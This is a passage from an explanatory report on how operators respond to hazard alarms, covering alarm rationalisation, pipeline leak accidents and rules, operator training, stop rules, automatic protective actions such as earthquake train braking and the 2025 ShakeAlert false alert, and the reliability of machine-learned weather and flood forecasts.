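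Officials in Texas and Valencia had to weigh different risks. Moving people at night can put them on flooded roads, and a needless evacuation may make them slower to leave next time. These are good reasons to hesitate over an evacuation, but much weaker reasons to hold back a phone message, which has few drawbacks. Under the cost-loss rule, officials should send a message at a far lower probability of disaster than they would need to order an evacuation. In Kerr County, the message could have advised people near the river to stay awake and be ready to move. In Valencia, it could have told people to keep away from the ravines while officials met to decide on other measures.

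## What do training and alarm management achieve?

Alarm management can greatly reduce the number of alarms, and some kinds of training make people check automated advice more carefully. Most of the experiments used students, and there is little evidence from working control rooms that either measure makes operators respond sooner to a real hazard. Many companies also have stop rules, which take part of the decision away from the operator, but the evidence for them is even weaker.

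### How a team reviews its alarms

The central step of alarm management is *rationalisation*, in which a team reviews every alarm and decides whether it should exist. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends a facilitator, experts from several disciplines and feedback from operators. At an existing site, the team can start from a database of alarms, but the reason for adding a particular alarm is often unclear.

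For each alarm, the team asks what the operator should do when it sounds. This is how a team might treat five alarms on an invented pipeline:

| Alarm | What should the operator do? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure falling fast along the line | Shut down and close valves within minutes | Keep, high priority |
| Storage tank nearly full | Divert the flow within half an hour | Keep, medium priority |
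| Pump stopped | Restart it or start the spare | Keep, but silence it when the operator stopped the pump on purpose |
| Data link lost for ten seconds | Nothing, unless the link stays down | Sound only after five minutes |
| Maintenance due this week | Nothing now | Remove, and put it in the daily log |

EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) bases an alarm's priority on how bad the consequences would be if operators did not respond, and how soon they would follow. This is the fourth edition of the industry guide that engineers know as EEMUA 191.

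A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre says an existing site may be able to start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. This approach could have helped the Washington Metro in 2009, when a small share of its track circuits produced most of the alarms.

Some alarms can be kept from repeating with just a *deadband*, a gap between the value that triggers an alarm and the value that clears it. At Refugio, the low-pressure alarm cleared because the pressure rose just past the alarm's limit of 210 pounds per square inch. If the alarm had cleared only above 220, it would have remained on the controller's screen.

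Removing alarms can also remove useful information. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting the recommendations of EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth of their original number. Companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing.

### How many alarms are too many?

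The targets below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's summary of industry standards, mainly ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016, the current edition). The summary also draws on the third edition of EEMUA 191, which the 2024 edition has replaced, so EEMUA's figures may have changed.

| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
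| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Under 5 (EEMUA: under 10) | More than 20 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target alarm rate for normal operation is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the reading recover.

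Some alarms take much longer to handle than others. Chemical Engineering's *Understand Cure High Alarm Rates* says an operator can deal with several stopped pumps in ten minutes, but perhaps only a few high-level alarms from tanks in an hour. The crew of Platform Elly spent an hour on their first leak alarm.

Averages can also hide the worst periods. In an example from another Chemical Engineering article, alarms averaged 16.5 an hour, just below the level that would require action, but the rate was unacceptable for significant periods. A control room that meets the 1 percent target for alarm floods could still spend seven hours a month in them, possibly including the hours after a pipe bursts.

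A site's grade depends partly on the edition of the guide. In *EEMUA 191*, Nicolson (2014) graded the same alarm records under the second and third editions. The system was mostly "robust" under the second edition but "stable", the next grade down, under the third.

The larger problem is that these targets measure how many alarms operators receive, but very little of how operators respond. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, a review of such measures, found that only a small fraction of standards and guidelines take operators' actions into account. Platform Elly's eight leak alarms in 14 hours would not have exceeded any alarm-rate target, but the crew dismissed them all.

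### Do fewer alarms lead to better responses?

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005) describes a 1996 spill near Gramercy, Louisiana, in which a controller misread an alarm showing that more liquid was entering the pipeline than leaving it. The alarm sounded 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another. An hour later, the same kind of alarm sounded on its own, and he reacted. This suggests that the other alarms had distracted him the first time, although by the second he may also have had more evidence of a leak.

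After the accident, the company cut its leak alarms from between 150 and 200 a day to 60. The NTSB accepted this as adequate but gave no figures on whether controllers responded better. Sixty alarms a day is about 22,000 a year. If the company had one leak a year that set off a single alarm, about 1 alarm in 22,000 would be true, compared with about 1 in 64,000 before. Controllers would have more time for each alarm, but almost every alarm would still be false.

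*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) measured the responses of 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group received every alarm, and a second had a rationalised system that filtered out non-critical ones. A third group had the same filtered alarms, with procedures on screen instead of on paper, and a fourth had all of this plus advice from an AI system.

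In the hardest of three scenarios, part of the cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. The participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Those with rationalised alarms failed significantly less often than those without. In the two scenarios without an alarm flood, failure rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models that give quite different chances of success in the flood:

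| Model | All alarms | Rationalised alarms | Plus on-screen procedures | Plus AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Both models show better results with rationalised alarms than with the full set. Their results conflict on whether the other aids helped or did harm, and failure rates in the groups with these aids did not differ significantly from one step to the next.

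Every scenario contained a real fault, so the experiment tested whether people could find the important alarm among many. It did not test whether they would believe a true alarm after a hundred false ones, a problem closer to the one on Platform Elly.

### Can a computer predict who will respond correctly?

Amazu and colleagues also used a Bayesian network to predict from the simulator's records whether each participant would succeed. The records covered how quickly people reacted, how many screens they opened and how many alarms they acknowledged. The network was right 89.5 percent of the time. It identified 78 percent of the failures, and 84 percent of its predictions of failure were correct.

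Participants succeeded in about 72 percent of the trials, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be right that often. Based on the network's own success rates, a forecaster who predicted failure in the flood and success everywhere else would be right about 82 percent of the time. The records of behaviour therefore added only about 7 percentage points of accuracy to that second forecast.

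The number of alarms was the best single predictor, but it is partly a result of failing, because a participant who is losing control of a reactor sets off more alarms. The records also covered each whole scenario, whereas a supervisor would need a prediction while there was still time to help.

The time participants took to make their first adjustment did not help predict success. This matters to companies that judge operators by how fast they react, since a fast response can be wrong.

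### What the 2005 pipeline study changed

The Gramercy spill was one of 13 accidents from 1992 to 2004 examined in the NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines*. In ten of them, some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident worse. The main problem was the delay between recognising a leak and starting to limit it, and a better leak detector alone would not solve that.

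The NTSB's survey of control centres found that 26 of 78 had no plan for reviewing their alarms, and only 23 of 91 had simulators. More than a quarter of companies did not rank alarms by priority. The board recommended clearer screens, alarm reviews, training with simulated leaks, and leak-detection software on most lines. It also wanted accident reports to record how long controllers had been on duty and awake.

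PHMSA at first encouraged all 421 hazardous-liquid pipeline companies to review the findings, according to Safety+Health's *PHMSA warns operators about hazardous liquid leaks*. It issued binding rules in 2009, and companies had to meet the main alarm and training requirements by August 2012.

The current rule in the eCFR requires companies to have a written alarm plan. At least once a year, they must check the thresholds of safety alarms and confirm that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. Each month, they must identify any safety alarms that staff have switched off. The rule sets no maximum number of alarms.

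The rule requires controllers' training to include exercises on a simulator or on paper. Since January 2018 it has also required team exercises for controllers and the people who work with them. It does not set how often controllers must practise.

The published accident investigations do not show whether these rules made responses faster. Enbridge took more than 17 hours to recognise the Marshall rupture in 2010, before most of the rules applied. The San Pedro Bay crew spent 14 hours troubleshooting in 2021, and Third Coast's instruments indicated a leak for more than 11 hours in 2023. Very slow responses still happen, but investigators choose serious accidents, so these three cases do not reveal a trend. A fair test would compare the time from the first SCADA sign to shutdown for all reported leaks before and after 2012, adjusting for leak size.

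The NTSB has since promoted a broader remedy, safety management systems, in which companies continually look for risks and correct them. According to the NTSB's *Pipeline Safety Management Systems*, companies with 85 percent of US pipeline mileage have adopted one. The board says these systems can significantly reduce serious accidents, but its evidence is four accidents that it believes such a system would have prevented or made less severe. One of these was a series of gas explosions in Massachusetts in 2018, three years after the company had begun to introduce its system.

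### Which kinds of training work?

Pipeline controllers learn mainly on the job, which makes them good at everyday work but gives them little experience of leaks. Suppose a controller works a quarter of the hours on the imaginary pipeline that leaks once in 20 years. Over a 20-year career, that controller has about a 1 in 5 chance of being on shift for at least one leak, but will hear about 44 false alarms.

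Reading procedures and passing a test may not prepare controllers to recognise leaks. Training coordinators told the NTSB that oral and written tests might not be the best way to teach this skill. They said controllers had the most trouble understanding leak-detection tools and the screens that show how readings change over time.

Simulators let controllers practise with these tools. DNV's *Simulation-based pipeline operator training* describes how companies connect a training copy of their SCADA system to a simulated pipeline, so that the screens look and behave as they do at work. Coordinators who used simulators called them invaluable for leak training. After the 2003 blackout, NERC concluded that grid operators needed to practise handling abnormal situations.

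These are informed opinions, but they don't show how much faster simulator-trained controllers recognise a real leak. Trainees in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which they don't on an ordinary shift. A more realistic course would mix leaks with false alarms and difficult but harmless restarts, without telling trainees in advance which was which.

Another kind of training exposes people to automation failures. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this on 24 people who ran a simulated process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes in training checked more of the evidence before accepting its later diagnoses. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

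This qualifies the earlier finding by Parasuraman and Manzey that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Experience of failures may still reduce over-trust. But it could also lead operators to dismiss more alarms if, like the controllers on Platform Elly, they already believe that their system is often wrong. Operators who hear many false alarms probably also need to experience an alarm that seems to have a harmless cause but turns out to be true.

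Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998), imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

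Accountability can also push operators the wrong way if they have to justify every needless shutdown but not every decision to keep pumping.

### What a stop rule takes away from the operator

With a stop rule, the controller only has to decide whether a stated condition has occurred, not whether the pipe is leaking. Managers can weigh the consequences of a shutdown against those of a spill beforehand, when nobody is tired or under pressure.

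The judgement left to the controller depends on the wording of the shutdown rule. "Shut down if you suspect a leak" leaves most of the decision to the controller, while "Shut down if the outflow is more than 10 percent below the inflow for ten minutes" leaves very little.

A strict rule is practical only if the condition that triggers it rarely occurs without a real hazard. On the imaginary pipeline, where a shutdown costs $50,000 and $20 million is at stake, stopping for every alarm pays for itself if at least 1 alarm in 400 is true. If the pipeline leaks once in 20 years, it can have about 20 alarms a year before the rule loses money. At the same costs, a company with 60 leak alarms a day would need about 55 real leaks a year to justify the rule. Its controllers would have to break the rule to keep the pipeline running.

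Companies therefore need to reduce false alarms before they impose a strict stop rule. The NTSB noted that one unnecessary shutdown costs little compared with a large spill, but the total cost grows with every false alarm.

### Who protects a person who stops without cause?

US control-room rules do not require a pipeline company to have a stop rule, nor do they protect a controller who shuts down a sound pipeline. But according to the eCFR, a company may deviate from its control-room procedures only when necessary for safe operation, and it must keep documents to show this. In principle, a company should therefore have to justify ignoring its own stop rule.

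Much depends on how managers react to an unnecessary shutdown. They can protect controllers by judging the decision on whether the condition for shutting down was met, even if the pipe turns out to be sound. They can also require controllers to get permission to keep pumping instead of permission to stop.

A rule that protects operators who stop a pipeline doesn't prevent someone else from restarting it. The crews at Marshall and San Pedro Bay both stopped the pumps, then restarted them before anyone had ruled out a leak. A better rule would also specify who can approve a restart and require a check that doesn't depend on the disputed instruments. For an underwater pipeline, that check might involve waiting for daylight and sending someone to inspect the whole route.

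Written rules can fail for other reasons. At Marshall, staff used a draft procedure to start the ten-minute limit later, so a rule should specify exactly when its time limit starts. The San Pedro Bay controllers had a clear rule but no formal training on the leak detector. A crew can also follow a rule with the wrong threshold, as happened with the overheating bearing on the way to East Palestine.

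### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by the kind of evidence behind them, starting with controlled experiments.

| Measure | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with automation failures | Controlled experiment: people checked more | Small study of over-trust, not dismissal |
| Rationalised alarms | Controlled experiment: fewer failures in an alarm flood | Mostly students, and no false alarms to learn from |
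| Accountability | Controlled experiments with mixed results | No significant effect when imposed on pilots |
| Regular review of leak alarms | Field comparison: one company cut alarms by about two-thirds | No figures on controllers' responses |
| Simulator practice on leaks | Recommendation after accidents, and trainers' opinions | No comparison of response times |
| Team exercises | Recommendation after Marshall | No comparison of response times |
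| Stop rules | Investigators' estimates of how much oil an earlier shutdown would have saved | Little evidence on how often crews obey them |

A measure that works in an experiment may not work in a control room. Simulator practice may well help more than accountability, even though it ranks lower here. It gives operators experience that investigators have repeatedly found they lack, and a company can use it without waiting for a perfect study.

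The most useful missing evidence is a field comparison of how crews respond to alarms. A company could improve the alarms at half its consoles first, then run unannounced drills at all of them. It would record how long each crew took to stop the simulated pipeline and also how often crews stopped it when there was no leak, because response time alone would favor a crew that shut down at every alarm.

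Some of this research may be easier to do outside working control rooms. BIC Magazine's *Abnormal situation response* describes PHMSA-funded research at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, where researchers can use a laboratory to test how alarm displays and workload affect decisions under pressure.

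## When should the system act without waiting for an operator?

A system should act on its own when the hazard would arrive before a person could respond, a wrong action would do little harm and be easy to undo, and there is a safe state to fall back on. Slowing a train meets these conditions fairly well, but other automatic actions meet only some of them.

| Automatic action | Time available | Cost if the warning is false | Is the result safe? |
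|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trains before an earthquake | Seconds | Delays | Usually |
| Cut power to a faulty line | A fraction of a second | An outage, often for hours | Safe from fire, but not for people who depend on electricity |
| Close a pipeline valve | Minutes | Lost supply, possibly a pressure surge | Usually, if the pumps also stop |
| Open a dam's gates | Often hours | Flooding downstream | No |

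Hospitals have generators for power cuts, but generators can fail, and patients at home may have no backup. Dam gates are a worse candidate for automatic opening. In FEMA's example, opening a sixth gate flooded local roads, so a stuck sensor that opened the gates at night could cause the flooding the dam is meant to prevent. Dam engineers also usually have time to check a second gauge.

### How an earthquake warning slows a train

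An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The P-wave travels at about 6 kilometres a second and rarely causes damage. The S-wave shakes the ground much harder but travels at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Data travels far faster than either, so sensors near the epicentre can warn places that the S-wave has not yet reached.

*ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey runs on the US West Coast. Once P-waves reach at least four stations, software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. Where sensors are dense, the first alert typically goes out 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake starts. Another program predicts how strongly each area will shake on the Modified Mercalli scale, where IV is light shaking and VI is strong. Railways and other users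 choose, within limits, how much predicted shaking triggers an action.

Suppose an alert goes out 5 seconds after an earthquake starts and reaches a railway's computers 2 seconds later. By then the S-wave has travelled about 25 kilometres, so trains closer than that get no warning. Trains 50 kilometres away get about 7 seconds, and those 100 kilometres away get about 22.

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) automatically slows its trains, which run at up to 70 miles an hour, to about 27 when the predicted earthquake intensity is above IV. Braking from 70 to 27 takes about 14 seconds if a train loses 3 miles an hour each second. Even a 10-second warning is useful, because a train could slow to 40 miles an hour and lose about two-thirds of its kinetic energy.

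When sensors along the tracks detected an earthquake, a bell used to ring in BART's control centre, and supervisors decided whether to radio the drivers. In 2012, BART connected its computers to the regional earthquake network so that trains would slow automatically. Supervisors still decide afterwards whether the trains should stop completely, although one BART manager described the change at the time as "taking the person out of the loop".

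A needless slowdown does fairly little harm. Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026) reports delays of up to 20 minutes after an earthquake of about magnitude 4.2, though it does not establish whether computers or staff slowed the trains. If a slowdown cost $100,000 in passengers' time and a derailment cost $100 million, slowing the trains would be worthwhile whenever it had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a derailment.

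There is little evidence yet of how much the Californian systems reduce derailments. BART's system worked as intended during the magnitude 6.0 Napa earthquake of 2014, but no trains were running at 3:20 in the morning. Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* reports that a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in April 2025 halted three trains on Metrolink, the Los Angeles area's commuter railway. Those trains might well have been safe even if they had kept running.

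### What happened on Japan's high-speed lines

Japan's high-speed trains, the Shinkansen, have faced much stronger earthquakes. On 11 March 2011, a sensor on the Miyagi coast first detected the Tohoku earthquake at 14:46:39. It did not send a command until 24 seconds later, when the shaking there passed a set threshold.

According to the Government of Japan (2013), the S-wave triggered that command. The system cut power to about 170 kilometres of line, which applied the trains' emergency brakes about three seconds later. Two trains in that section were travelling at about 270 kilometres an hour, and their brakes came on about 10 seconds before the strong shaking arrived.

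Ten seconds is too short to stop such a train. If it lost 3 kilometres an hour each second, it would still be travelling at 240 kilometres an hour when the shaking arrived and would need another 80 seconds to stop. JR East (2011), the company that runs the line, credits the early warning with preventing derailments among trains "in service". A train on a test run did derail at Sendai station that afternoon (Japan Transport Safety Board, *Railway Accident Investigation Report*, 2013). The braking probably helped the trains in service, but nobody can say how many would have derailed without it.

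When the earthquake is close, the warning may come too late. In the 2004 Niigata earthquake, an alarm sounded one second after a sensor detected the P-wave, but severe shaking reached one train less than three seconds after that, and it derailed. Another Shinkansen derailed in March 2022 even though the line had automatic emergency braking. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake's 2nd jolt* (2022) reports the safety board's early view that a second jolt may have knocked it off the rails. EERI's *Quick Quake Briefing* (2022) says that 16 of the train's 17 cars derailed but all 78 people aboard were unharmed. Slower speed may have helped, though the design of the train and track could also explain why no one was hurt.

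### The earthquake that never happened

Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a warning for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People as far away as San Francisco got phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) reports that staff on watch checked the data and removed the event, but could do so only after the alert had gone out.

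USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reports the preliminary finding that the software misread data from five stations near the California-Nevada border as an earthquake.

| Stations | Cause of the false reading |
|---|---|
| Three | Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres |
| One | A malfunctioning seismometer |
| One | Local noise in an urban area |

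Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, adds that a faulty power system at one Nevada station contributed to the false alert. Angie Lux, a ShakeAlert scientist, said that this station caused the transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data. USGS acknowledged that its safeguards "proved insufficient".

The system had made other kinds of mistakes before. In 2021, for example, it estimated a real magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Truckee, California, as a magnitude 6, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California*.

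### Why four stations were not enough

Requiring readings from four stations protects well against independent faults, but less well against shared ones. Suppose each station gives a false reading at 1 moment in 1,000. If the faults are independent, all four give false readings together at only 1 moment in a trillion. But suppose three of the stations share a data link that fails at 1 moment in 100,000, making all three give false readings. If the fourth station still fails independently, the chance that the link fails while the fourth station gives a false reading is 1 in 100 million, 10,000 times as high.

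The five stations in Nevada and California therefore provided much less confirmation than five independent stations would have. If the three communications failures had one cause, the five stations had only three separate faults among them, which the software counted as five pieces of evidence.

ShakeAlert has another safeguard, which also appears to have failed. For five seconds after the first alert, it sends nothing to places more than 100 kilometres from the epicentre, because early estimates are often too high. McGuire and colleagues describe a May 2023 earthquake near Prattville, California, that was first estimated at magnitude 6.4. The estimate fell to 5.5 within five seconds, so the pause kept a needless phone alert from reaching Sacramento. San Francisco is well over 100 kilometres from Carson City, so the false alert must have lasted beyond the pause. Waiting for more data is less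 useful when the data comes from the same faulty stations.

The software could count stations on one data link as a single source, or check whether neighbouring stations that should have detected the earthquake did so. But the second option would take about 3 seconds, because ShakeAlert's stations are about 20 kilometres apart and the P-wave needs that long to travel between them. Waiting that long would widen the zone with no warning from about 25 kilometres to about 35, and the people in the added ring would be among those in most danger.

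ShakeAlert had already shown a problem with stray readings a year earlier. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) examines the system's response to a real magnitude 7.0 earthquake off northern California on 5 December 2024. A false reading from one station happened to keep the estimated location accurate. The system gave some places useful warning, but Lux and colleagues listed how it handled such readings among the issues that needed work.

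It isn't clear whether the false alert slowed any trains, because neither USGS's account nor the news reports mention railways. Phone alerts in San Francisco don't show that trains slowed, because the MyShake app sends alerts where the predicted intensity is III and the government's wireless alerts start at IV, while BART slows its trains only above IV. BART's trains therefore probably kept running normally.

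Even with very few false alerts, most automatic slowdowns will turn out to have been unnecessary, because a real earthquake is not necessarily dangerous. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* quotes MyShake as saying that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, so one false alert is a good record for a system that acts automatically. But the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* reports that the 41 public alerts up to September 2023 were all for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage, and that the system missed 12 others.

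### Cutting power within a tenth of a second

Power lines have long had automatic protection, because a short circuit can start a fire before anyone sees it on a screen. The main breaker on a line usually waits briefly so that a fuse nearer the fault can blow first and only a few streets lose power. When the fire risk is high, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, uses much faster settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second of detecting a problem, such as a branch falling into a line. These settings cut the power only when something seems to have gone wrong on the line, unlike a planned shutoff ahead of forecast wind.

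PG&E tried the settings in 2021 on 11,500 miles of line, and reported 80 percent fewer ignitions on those circuits than the average for the previous three years. The programme now covers PG&E's 44,000 miles of line in and near high-risk areas, which serve 2 million customers. For 2024 the company reported 65 percent fewer ignitions than the 2018–2020 average.

Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons. PG&E (2025) based the second one on conditions in which a fire was more likely to be destructive, which removes some of the effect of a mild year. But the company was also trimming trees, covering wires and burying lines. Utilities also tend to introduce such measures after unusually bad years, so ignitions might have fallen somewhat anyway. Switching on the settings for randomly chosen circuits would have given a better estimate. Still, the reported falls are large and a shorter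 arc releases less heat, so the settings probably do prevent many fires, even if the true reduction is smaller than 65 percent.

They also cause many outages. The California Public Utilities Commission counted more than 500 in roughly the first three months, affecting over 560,000 customers, or about 1,100 per outage. Some of those customers would have lost power under the normal settings too. The outages come without notice, and power is slow to return because, according to PG&E's *Wildfire Safety Outages*, crews patrol the line before turning it back on.

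An outage can disable medical equipment at home, or a phone that someone needs to receive an evacuation order. When the state's wildfire-safety regulator, Energy Safety (2024), approved PG&E's fire plan, it also required progress on evaluating the safety effects of these settings. To judge them properly, the regulator would need to know how many outages it takes to prevent one ignition and how much harm those outages do, but PG&E's percentages don't show either.

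### Should pipeline valves close by themselves?

An automatic shutoff valve closes when the pressure or flow in a pipeline crosses a limit, whereas a remote-control valve waits for a controller's command. In 2022 PHMSA began to require one of these valves or an equivalent technology on most new and entirely replaced onshore pipelines at least 6 inches in diameter. Oil and gas associations had supported "automated valves" on new gas transmission lines, but INGAA's *Joint Association Comments on PHMSA's Automated Valve Proposed Rulemaking* includes remote-control valves in that term, so their support wasn't specifically for valves that close without a controller's command.

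The main objection to automatic valves is that they may close by accident. The US Government Accountability Office warned in 2013 that this could cut off customers or even cause a rupture. If a town loses its gas supply in winter, the gas company's staff may have to visit every home to relight appliances safely.

Closing a valve quickly in an oil pipeline stops a heavy column of moving liquid, which raises the pressure. The rise is roughly the liquid's density times the speed of a pressure wave through it times the change in flow speed. For oil with a density of 850 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,000 metres a second and a flow of 1.5 metres a second, that is about 1.3 million pascals, or 185 pounds per square inch, on top of the existing pressure. Engineers can reduce the surge by closing the valve slowly, stopping the pumps or adding a relief valve.

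The cost-loss rule can include this danger. On the imaginary pipeline, where a shutdown costs $50,000, closing the valve was worthwhile if at least 1 alarm in 400 was true. If each closure also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20 million rupture, its average cost would rise to $70,000 and the threshold to 1 in 286. Closing the valve on every alarm would still be worthwhile, since 1 alarm in 185 is true. If the chance of a rupture were 1 in 100, the threshold would be 1 in 80, and the valve should not close on the alarm alone.

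PHMSA accepted either kind of valve, so companies that fear accidental closures can keep a controller in charge, but the controller still has to recognise the rupture. GPA Midstream (2020), a trade association, asked PHMSA to drop a proposed 10-minute deadline for identifying a rupture and to allow extensions of a 30-minute deadline for closing the valves. In the final rule, PHMSA kept the 30-minute deadline but counted it from when the company identifies the rupture. Enbridge would have had little trouble meeting that deadline at Marshall, because nearly all the delay came before its staff recognised the rupture.

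A pipeline controller can check the main readings within minutes, but the crews at San Pedro Bay, Marshall and Third Coast took far longer to act. Having time to react would therefore be a poor reason, on its own, to leave shutdowns to people. One compromise would be for the system to stop the pumps and close the valves after a set number of minutes unless the controller could point to independent evidence that the pipe was sound. The company would also have to control restarts, as it would with a stop rule.

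### What happens to human error and skill

Automation doesn't remove human error, because people still design, set up and maintain the equipment, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers often automate a task because they consider operators unreliable, but that designers make mistakes too, and operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.

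Automatic action can be dangerous when equipment fails. In the train crash near Fort Totten, the speed command came from an automatic system with a faulty track circuit. In a less serious case in 2023, someone scheduled a test of the MyShake earthquake warning app for 10:19 a.m. Greenwich time instead of Pacific time, which woke users at 3:19 a.m.

An automated system's errors can be worse than an operator's because they recur whenever the same conditions arise. They can also be easier to fix, since correcting a valve's threshold protects every later shift, while a lesson one controller learns may be lost when that person retires.

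Bainbridge also argued that automation erodes operators' skills. People keep a skill by using it and learn how a process behaves by controlling it, so operators get less chance to do either when a machine does the work for years. They still have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

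Loss of operator skill is a weaker objection to earthquake braking than to automatic control of a dam or pipeline. Drivers can't respond to a P-wave they can't feel, so BART lost little skill by automating the first few seconds. The difficulty comes after a strong earthquake, when operators may have to drive the normally automatic trains by hand to the next station, over track that could be damaged.

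Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if they couldn't. BART tests its system every quarter by simulating an earthquake during normal service. In the drill described in BART's *October 16* (2025), trains automatically slow to 27 miles an hour and then stop briefly. The drill tests the braking well but gives drivers little practice at moving a train over track that nobody has inspected.

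## Does machine learning change the problem?

Machine learning improves some hazard forecasts but leaves most of the operator's problem unchanged. A dam engineer with a more accurate forecast still has to choose a threshold for action and weigh the consequences of acting against those of waiting. The new models' errors can also be hard to foresee, and agencies replace the models so often that operators have little time to learn how each one behaves.

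An engineer chooses the threshold of an ordinary alarm, whereas a machine-learned model gets its rules from examples. In weather forecasting, older physics models and machine-learned models both start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The physics models then solve equations on a supercomputer, while the machine-learned models apply patterns from decades of past weather, which takes minutes on a single chip.

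### Where the new models are in use

Weather agencies have gone furthest in adopting machine learning. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run its machine-learned model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The US agency NOAA now runs a similar model, AIGFS, along with an AI ensemble and a hybrid ensemble that combines AI with physics-based modelling.

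River forecasters use these models too. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* describes how AIFS feeds the European and global flood-awareness systems. Google forecasts river floods with its own model. Wittenberg's *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* (2026) reports that the company now issues flash-flood forecasts in 150 countries.

California's state fire service uses software to look for smoke in pictures from more than 1,000 cameras. Many utilities use machine learning to spot unusual vibration or heat in pumps and transformers. Language models are newer to control rooms, where operators have so far used them mainly to search and summarise documents.

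### Do they fail on record-breaking weather?

A model that learns from past weather might do badly when conditions go beyond what it has seen. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on heat over land in 2022, comparing two Google ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A temperature counted as a record when it passed the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

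Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' forecasts of heat records were 21 and 24 percent better than the physics ensemble's on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble had predicted, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI ensembles.

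Earlier comparisons had favoured physics models, but Wessel and colleagues attribute much of that result to an unfair test. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 degrees or a record 42. A model that minimises squared error will forecast 39, which is always wrong by 3 and so has a squared error of 9. Forecasting 42 would be exactly right half the time and wrong by 6 otherwise, for an average squared error of 18. A model that gives only one number may therefore never predict the record, even if it had all the information it needed. An operator who cares about extremes should ask for the ensemble, which is a set of forecasts showing the range of possible outcomes.

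The AI ensembles' advantage is smaller when forecasts are tested against thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, 50 to 52 percent of heat records were higher than every AI ensemble member's forecast, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics ensemble. A grid dispatcher who took the hottest AI forecast as the worst case would have prepared for too little heat in about half of those cases.

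The study also covers only one year and one kind of weather. ECMWF found that AIFS helps less with extreme rain, mainly because it divides the world into 28-kilometre cells, while the physics model uses 9-kilometre cells. So good results on heat are a poor reason to trust an AI forecast of rain over a narrow valley like the Ahr.

### Flood models with opposite weaknesses

The evidence on floods depends heavily on what researchers count as a correct prediction. Google's scientists counted a prediction as correct if the modelled river passed its own threshold within two days of the real river passing its own. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, retested Google's first global model using the real river's threshold for both and requiring both to pass it on the same day. Under this test, the model caught fewer than 6 percent of 100-year floods, and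 about 1 percent of its 100-year flood predictions were correct.

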